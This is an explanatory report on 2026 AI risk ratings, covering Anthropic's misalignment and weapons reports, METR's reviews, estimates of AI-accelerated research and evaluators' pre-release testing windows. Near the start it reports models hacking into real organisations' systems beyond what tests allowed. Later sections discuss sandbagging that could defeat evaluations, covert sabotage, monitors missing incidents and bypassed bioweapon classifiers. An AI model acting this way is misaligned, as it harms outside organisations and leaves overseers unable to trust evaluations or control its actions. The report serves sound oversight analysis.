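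Anthropic had disclosed three of these on 30 July. Its models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported another incident. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond what the exercise allowed and affected real people and organisations.

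Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Those are real alignment problems, but they are very different from a model secretly sabotaging its developer. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic did not conclude that such sabotage had become more likely.

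Doubt can raise the overall estimate of a risk even if the most likely figure stays the same. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of understanding a model correctly. If the assessor is right, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000; if not, it is 1 in 10. The overall chance is then about 0.6%, and most of it comes from the possibility of a misunderstanding. If a surprising incident lowers the assessor's confidence to 85%, the overall chance rises to about 1.6%, although 1 in 1,000 is still the most likely figure.

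The incidents gave good reason for this kind of doubt. Anthropic's case for safety depends partly on noticing when a model misbehaves, but the company identified the first three incidents only when it went back through roughly 141,000 test transcripts. It missed a fourth in that search and found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. That incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, a month before Anthropic rated the risk from that model "very low but not negligible". Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

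When a one-word risk rating rises, readers can't tell whether the estimated risk went up or confidence in the estimate went down. Other institutions report the two separately. ICD 203, the US intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis, forbids analysts from combining a likelihood and a level of confidence in one sentence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, uses a separate scale for each. Anthropic did something similar in February, when it rated the danger from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

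The February and August misalignment ratings also cover different kinds of harm. In February Anthropic included harm that a model might do through "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes work. Mowshowitz notes that in August it excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. The rating went up even though it covered fewer kinds of harm, so Anthropic's view had probably shifted more than the change of label suggests.

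The new rating had little visible effect on the company's plans. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. The company didn't plan to release Model 2, but it told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it had never intended to release.

### The argument behind the August rating

Anthropic's definition of misalignment covers a model's internal computations as well as its behavior. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution Anthropic wrote for its models. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad enough range of inputs that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. It is "severe" if it could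 contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research or copying itself outside the company's control.

These definitions distinguish kinds of misalignment, but they don't help a reader interpret the ratings. Mowshowitz, who went through the report section by section, doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have strict definitions, so he calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

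Anthropic divides the risk into three parts. Each part is the product of the probability of the misalignment, the amount of harm it would do, and the share of that harm that the company's defences would not prevent. The table gives the company's wording for each part.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability or expected harm | Would Anthropic mitigate the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm "low" | "likely" |
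| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "very unlikely" to exist | "somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm "low", with less confidence | "likely" |

The argument needs three more claims. Anthropic says its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which means they probably can't plan or act against the company without leaving signs. It also says that the eight routes to catastrophe it considers are enough to judge the risk, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Mowshowitz points out that this last claim alone rules out a "very low" rating, since a total that includes a low risk can't be very low. That makes it harder to see how the arguments could "likely still support" the lower rating.

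Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could look for gaps in the reasoning but couldn't check whether the company's monitoring works as well as it says. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. METR had far more data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

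### What the words come to in numbers

A reader who wants numbers has to take them from another source. The calculation here uses two official scales as an illustration, and the results are not Anthropic's estimates. It covers only unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment. Anthropic considers such misalignment "very unlikely" to exist, and considers its catastrophic harm "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

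In ICD 203, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20% and "likely" means 55 to 80%. "Somewhat likely" is not on the scale. Reading it generously as "likely" leaves a 20 to 45% chance that the harm is not mitigated. The chance of unmitigated harm is then:

- at the lowest, 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%
- at the highest, 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09, or 9%

The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for anything from 0 to 10% and "likely" for 66 to 100%. By these definitions, the chance that a "very unlikely" event happens and a "likely" one doesn't is between zero and 3.4% (0.10 × 0.34), if the two are independent.

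Both calculations leave out the middle quantity, the harm a misaligned model would do if nobody stopped it. None of Anthropic's eight main claims gives a verbal estimate of that harm for pervasive misalignment, so the calculations treat a catastrophe as certain in that case. If the chance were only one in ten, the ICD 203 range would fall to between 0.1% and 0.9%.

The figures are higher on a less generous reading. Mowshowitz rejects the claim about mitigation, arguing that any pervasive misalignment that remains has gone undetected, and that a company is unlikely to have mitigated something it hasn't detected. ICD 203 defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45%. Using that range instead of the one for "likely" gives a roughly 3 to 16% chance of unmitigated harm.

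Anthropic would hardly call a 9% chance of catastrophe "low", so by "very unlikely" it presumably means a much smaller chance than US intelligence analysts do. The analysts' scale is a poor fit for catastrophes because its lowest phrase, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5%, while engineers in dangerous industries work with far smaller figures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and nobody can say whether the risk Anthropic calls "low" is higher or lower than that.

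### Why four reasons may be worth little more than one

Anthropic bases its judgment that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four weaker claims. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave. It also considers it "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training it gave these models produced such misalignment, and "unlikely" given the results of its alignment assessment.

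Several reasons together can justify a firmer conclusion than any one of them alone. But multiplying the chances that each one fails to rule out a misaligned model is valid only if the failures are independent, and here they could all have the same cause.

Suppose a model is severely misaligned, and each of four checks has a 30% chance of missing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the model can hide its misalignment from every check, and that otherwise each check independently has a 12.5% chance of missing it. Each check alone still has a 30% chance of missing it, but the chance that all four miss it is now just over 20%. A fifth check of the same type would barely change that figure.

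Anthropic's argument depends on the assumption that models lack strong covert capabilities. A clean record for earlier models or a good result in an alignment assessment is reassuring only if misalignment would have shown up. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false, and it lists that possibility among the report's limitations. The evidence for the assumption comes from tests in which models were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they did, but sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) could produce the same results.

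The probability of misalignment and the chance of mitigating its harm are linked too. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch harmful actions. If pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed through training, testing and months of use by staff, the monitoring has probably already missed something. Anthropic seems to allow for this, since it considers harm from pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, compared with "likely" in the other two cases, but Mowshowitz thinks the allowance is too small.

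### How people read probability words

In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office responsible, took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that his colleagues had agreed on the phrase without realising that they meant different probabilities by it, ranging from 20 to 80%.

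Climate science has produced the best experiments on this problem, because the IPCC publishes a table defining its probability terms and researchers can compare readers' guesses with it. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) reports a study in which more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries, working in 17 languages, read eight sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability that each conveyed. One sentence described more frequent heat waves and heavy rain as "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, but most people put it nearer 70%. Their estimates for unlikely events were also too close to 50%, so they thought those events more probable than the IPCC intended.

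Publishing a table of definitions doesn't ensure that readers understand the words as intended. In an earlier American experiment, Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that many people's estimates were outside the IPCC's ranges even when they had the table. The estimates also varied with people's politics and their beliefs about climate change. Printing the range beside the word in the sentence brought estimates closer to the official meaning than the table did, whatever the reader's politics. The 2014 study found the same improvement across languages.

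Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, found that people also gave the same probability phrase a higher probability when it described a more severe event. If readers treat AI risk the same way, many will take a "very unlikely" catastrophe to be more probable than Anthropic means. Readers who trust the company may also infer different probabilities from the same page than readers who distrust it. A rating such as "low risk" is probably vaguer still, because it combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

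### Are words better than made-up numbers?

Companies have decent reasons to avoid numbers. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind Anthropic is rating, so Anthropic can't calculate a frequency from past cases. A figure such as 0.7% would look like a measurement when it was a judgment, and people would quote it without the reasons behind it. A company's experts may also disagree. On automated research, Anthropic writes in the August report that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% and someone who thinks it is 3% can both accept a word such as "low".

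That last advantage is also the main objection to words, since the reader never learns that the authors disagreed. People can also often put useful numbers on their judgments. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to the ranges that common probability words cover. Rounding made the forecasts consistently less accurate, so the exact numbers had contained real information. This result applies only partly to AI catastrophes, because the forecasters found out within months or years whether they had been right and could learn from it, while people rating these risks cannot.

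Giving a range would address most of the worry about false precision. If Anthropic had written "low, by which we mean between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100", few readers would have mistaken that for a measurement. A range would also have clarified the dispute between Mowshowitz, who is inclined to rate the misalignment risk "medium", and Anthropic, which thinks its arguments probably support "very low". Without numbers, readers can't tell how much of that difference comes from using the words differently rather than from disagreeing about the models.

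### The February verdict that Anthropic took back

In February Anthropic also used "very low but not negligible" for the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. That rating depended heavily on safeguards, including its classifiers, payments to people who report ways to bypass them, and manual vetting of any user exempt from them.

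In August Anthropic disclosed that some conversations had bypassed those classifiers for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the gap covered 133 million exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security findings, says Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report. The company now says the risk in February was "low" rather than "very low".

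The size of the gap measures exposure, not harm. Most of the exchanges presumably had nothing to do with weapons, and a company's contractors are easier to identify than the general public. But the mistake was different from the doubt behind the misalignment rating. Anthropic could have judged its models' abilities and the strength of its classifiers perfectly in February and still got the risk wrong, because the classifiers weren't running everywhere it thought they were. Avoiding the mistake required checking where the classifiers were running, and more careful wording would not have helped.

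## What happens when tests can no longer rule a danger out?

Anthropic has no simple remedy when its models become too capable for its tests to rule out a danger. This happened in 2026 with the danger that AI models will take over AI research or greatly speed it up. In its February report, Anthropic rated this risk "very low", without the "but not negligible" that it added for sabotage and for known weapons. This was the most confident of the report's four ratings, but the main evidence for it was a survey of 16 employees.

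Models already write code and run experiments for the people who build them. If they could do nearly all of that work, each model could help produce the next one sooner. Anthropic is concerned that very fast progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries, even if people stayed in control of the technology. If the models had dangerous goals, they could cause a catastrophe themselves.

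### From replacing researchers to doubling the pace

In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to) the point" of automating all the work that research requires in certain key fields. It used AI research as a stand-in for the other fields. In the report's summary, it wrote that the model was "far from" being able to do this. That is a stronger claim, because a model can be neither very close to that point nor far from it.

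By August Anthropic had amended its policy four times, most recently on 8 July, and the August *Risk Report* included an updated threshold for automated AI research. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to speed it up, counting only the part of the increase that comes from automating AI research. Anthropic therefore has to estimate how fast it is improving its models now, how fast it improved them before AI helped, and how much of the difference is due to AI.

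A model could cross this threshold while people still made all the important decisions, so Anthropic treats a doubling as a "potential early warning" and not as proof that the danger has arrived. The main danger it has in mind is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, giving an "effective scaleup" of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year, far more than a doubling. "Effective" means counting better methods as if they were extra computing power.

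### The survey behind "very low"

Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do research by itself. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in spring 2026, the company relied mainly on its staff's opinions instead. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. If it couldn't do that job, it presumably couldn't do the work of the whole research staff.

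The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 gave a different answer. Anthropic then messaged those five directly and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that "none of the participants" believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

That was not quite true. When METR asked about the follow-ups, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five people had never directly answered the question. Anthropic may well be right that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer. METR later removed this criticism from an updated version of its review because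 it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The wide lowest category was a more serious problem than the miscount. Suppose all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague within three months, which is too high to rule a danger out. They would all have chosen the lowest answer, and Anthropic would have got the same result as if they had all thought the chance was 1 in 1,000. METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

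METR was also concerned that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the selection is a problem because some of the people who chose the lowest answer may also have misread the question, making the model look weaker, and Anthropic's follow-ups would not have caught that.

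The survey's wording pointed the same way. Its title named the safeguard level at stake, and its opening line told staff that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the wording and the small sample as minor issues. It considered the lack of finer-grained answers significant, and had equally strong doubts about whether people can judge such questions at all. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

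Anthropic had foreseen some of this when it described the follow-ups, writing that it expected such assessments "to become substantially more ambiguous in the future".

### How METR could agree with the rating and reject the case for it

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to show this. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on the report alone.

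Both conclusions can be true because a model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is weak. Suppose an engineer declares a bridge safe after asking 16 drivers how it feels to cross. If the bridge then carries heavy traffic for months without trouble, a second engineer can agree that it is safe and still reject the first engineer's method.

METR had two pieces of evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6. One was its own testing of the model, including estimates of how long a software task the model can complete. The other was months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes and some results from monitoring the pace of its own research. METR found this material helpful but still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low.

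Anthropic had no months of public experience to draw on when it decided to release Opus 4.6, and it won't have any when it decides on the next model. If a company keeps its strongest model for its own staff, as Anthropic did with Model 2, the public has no chance to see what it can do. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6 was not dangerous in this way, but it is no evidence that Anthropic's method would have caught a model that was.

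METR also had two objections to the argument's logic. Anthropic had assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. The second objection was that ruling out full automation is not enough, because progress could become dramatically faster if models did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, even with people still choosing what to study.

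The August threshold covers this possibility because it measures speed as well as replacement. Anthropic also looked into other fields that summer, though not in much depth. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimate of a 10% speed-up in robotics came from one interview.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic had a harder case to make. Its staff used the latest models constantly, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems. According to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of engineers now thought models might fully replace junior employees within several months. The question about junior researchers no longer offered much reassurance, so Anthropic argued instead that no model could "fully substitute" for its whole research staff, a much easier claim to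 defend.

Anthropic also had a new test, CoBench, to replace saturated ones. It uses real problems from inside the company that staff had already solved, and measures how often a model can find the root cause. To keep the test hard, Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview solved reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

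With that figure, Anthropic told readers roughly what result would change its mind, which it had not done for novel biological weapons. But two more gains the size of the one between Mythos 5 and Model 2 would take a model past 85%, so CoBench may not be useful for long. Scores also don't rise steadily with newer models. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than its successor, even though Anthropic had removed the problems Mythos Preview was best at.

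CoBench is about replacing researchers and can't show whether research has doubled in speed. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

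METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

The public sentence was accurate as a best guess, because the central estimate was below 2. But Anthropic told the public only that it was below the threshold, leaving out the uncertainty that mattered for that judgment. METR learned from the private version that the company was almost at the threshold and might be over it.

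### How much faster is the research?

Between August and October, Anthropic let METR's staff study internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interview about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but they would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

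People had already published several much larger numbers. The table shows how much the answer depends on what somebody measures.

| What the figure describes | When | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Staff productivity with Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4 times |
| Lines of code per engineer per day | April to June 2026 | 8 times |
| Staff's estimates of their own speed, in informal polls | October 2026 | About 12 times |
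| Indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | Summer 2026 | 1.97 times |
| Growth in combined test scores, METR's main analysis | Since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable assumptions | Since October 2025 | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | Since October 2025 | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | October 2026 | About 2 times |

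The large figures are mostly about how much individuals get done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that eight times as much code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the fourfold figure too. Taken literally, that figure would mean that Anthropic does as well with AI as it would without AI if every technical employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood thought that very unlikely.

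Even if staff really did their desk work 12 times faster, the company as a whole would not become 12 times faster. Suppose half of the work speeds up 12 times, while the other half, such as waiting for a model to train, takes as long as before. The whole job would then take about 54% as long as it used to, making it only about 1.8 times faster.

METR's figure of 1.9 comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but METR also had to choose which models to include and assume how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Changing such choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The interval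 alone therefore makes a speed-up of 1.1 look less plausible than it is.

The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would distort a comparison between them. METR also noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes any later increase look larger.

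Unreleased models mattered to METR's result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are also consistent with Anthropic having made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of later internal models made a lasting change look more likely. An earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7, compared with METR's 1.9. People outside the company could not have run METR's analysis because they had no scores for the internal models.

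METR also had evidence it could not publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Some of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, according to Mowshowitz, so it was probably not looking to confirm a prior belief.

Much of this caution disappeared as the news spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the finding by saying that development was moving "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, kept the range and warned that most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. A model may improve quickly at such tasks but much more slowly at deciding which experiments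 are worth running.

### Did AI cause a doubling?

METR also published a review of the automated research section of the August *Risk Report* on the same day. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low on 15 July. It also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then.

These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to come well before the danger. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Some researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon. If so, an early warning would be useful in 2026.

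The threshold counts only the speed-up from automating AI research, which helps explain why METR said "plausible" rather than "likely". METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas because AI did the setup. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October, but called this estimate very uncertain.

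A rough calculation shows how close the case is. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, which is below the threshold. But Anthropic's staff were already using AI before METR's comparison period ended in October 2025. If AI had been adding 15% to the pace throughout that period, the speed-up compared with no AI would be about 2.07, which is above the threshold. Nobody has measured the 15%, which is only an illustration, but an adjustment of that size is enough to reverse the answer.

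Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing separately, was less cautious. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view that, going by METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed".

### Why Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed

On 9 November, four days after METR's two documents came out, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It did not declare that they had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, who had accepted the estimate of a doubling as obvious, headed that part of the review of the new system card "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". (Autonomy threat model 2 is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research.)

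Mowshowitz had explained the principle behind this objection in August. Companies used to promise to take a certain action if a model reached a certain threshold. Mowshowitz now expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way round it. That may even be sensible in a particular case, but a commitment means little if the company can decide, once the time comes, that this case shouldn't count.

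Anthropic had already given most of the reasons for holding back. A doubling counts only if automation caused it, and the company's staff disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. In August, Anthropic argued that AI had not caused the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, responded to METR's findings by saying that AI was speeding up the research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic can also point out that METR, which saw more of the evidence than any other outsider, found the risk low.

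In its September card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic had argued differently, rating the risk as low partly because the model's ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends". That would be reassuring if the trend were steady, but METR estimates that it has been running at about twice its earlier rate. A model can be on trend while the trend is heading over the threshold. Anthropic also wrote that the model was still well below its human researchers, which is relevant to full automation but doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled.

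Anthropic's caution about the cause is reasonable, because the evidence doesn't show that AI alone has doubled the pace. But Anthropic describes the threshold as an early warning, and a company that waits for firm proof will usually give such a warning late. By November, Anthropic's private estimate and METR's review both made a crossing plausible, and METR's best guess for the overall speed-up was 2. "We can't rule out that we have crossed it" would have been a fairer verdict than "not crossed", and Anthropic had been willing to say something like it about Opus 4 with less outside evidence.

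The cost of saying so was different this time. Anthropic's policy lists safeguards that it plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold. They include:

- ambitious security projects to keep out even the world's best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for signs of trouble
- regular, systematic assessments of how its models tend to behave
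- an internal team that is better at getting round the company's safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to try

Mowshowitz judged in August that Anthropic was not close to completing all of these. In 2025 the company could say it was unsure about Opus 4 and switch on safeguards it had already built. If it had declared this threshold crossed in November, it would probably also have had to admit that its preparations were late. Anthropic decides for itself whether the threshold has been crossed, and it benefits from concluding that it hasn't, though this doesn't prove that the unfinished work influenced its decision.

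Better tests might have settled the matter, but they are getting harder to make. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's own tests of public models later in November. They concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the tests that make up the index behind METR's figure of 1.9.

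### The same danger at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI says more flatly that none of its GPT-5.6 models "reach" the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches High if its help, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every researcher at the company a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Anthropic's early warning comes at a doubling of speed, so Anthropic could cross its own threshold at a speed far below OpenAI's Critical level.

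Google also has a threshold for models that could automate AI research. When a Gemini 4 model has not crossed a threshold, Google usually describes it as "not reached". Google gives no speed-up figure with either "reach" or "not reached" that an outsider could check or dispute. Critics can argue over whether Anthropic's figure is 1.8 or 2.1 because Anthropic chose a numerical threshold and let METR examine its data.

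## How long do outside evaluators get with a model before release?

METR had from August to October 2026 to study how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Evaluators who test a new model before its release usually get much less time. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people or sabotage their work, had three days with GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it.

Developers and evaluators disclose only some of these access windows. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the public figures up to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. Most entries quote a system card or an evaluator's report, but some errors may remain. For later models, the table uses METR (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, and *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release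 Testing* (Ticong, 2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1. CAISI is the US government's counterpart to the UK's AISI.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Access window | Subject or version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | "a number of weeks" | A February checkpoint |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates | Versions from several stages of training |
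| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 days | Autonomy and AI research |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Autonomy and AI research |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week | Autonomy |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Autonomy |
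| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | AI research, uncontrolled copying, sabotage |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | Under a week | An early version (AISI) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | AI research, uncontrolled copying |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Red-teaming, for part of the week |
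| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not listed |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Biology, on two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 (preview) | METR | Not stated | Software tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | AISI | None, according to the Financial Times | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo | Three days | Deception and sabotage |
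| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | AISI | "limited" | Alignment, ease of monitoring |

The table by miclchen lists only models with a stated or approximate length of access, so it leaves out many that outsiders tested. Claude Fable 5 and 5.2, Gemini 4 and Meta's agent Muse have no row, but that isn't evidence that nobody tested them or that testers were rushed. Most of the rows are for OpenAI and Anthropic models because those companies publish more about outside testing, so the table can't show which developer gives evaluators the least time.

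### Days of access and days of work

Evaluators rarely spend their whole access period testing. Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, but miclchen warns that this doesn't amount to seven days of evaluation. Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice". CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, and red-teaming took at least two or three days of it.

Even the length of a single evaluation period can be unclear. OpenAI's system card for o3 lists 15 days for work that METR reported as three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days, but differ by six days if both are in calendar days.

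Developers also need time to act on what the testers find. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. That left OpenAI six days before the launch, and it had five days for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 about two weeks before release, leaving OpenAI more time to fix any problems, although SecureBio's testing period was shorter than METR's.

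The public may wait much longer for the results. Going by the dates in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR published its report on GPT-4o on 7 August 2024, 86 days after the model's release. Its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, came out that April.

The number of days also doesn't show what the evaluator had to work with. For GPT-4.5, METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version with fewer safeguards, the model's unedited written reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR had also received answers to a checklist for GPT-5, which gave it information that another week of the same tests couldn't. It wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

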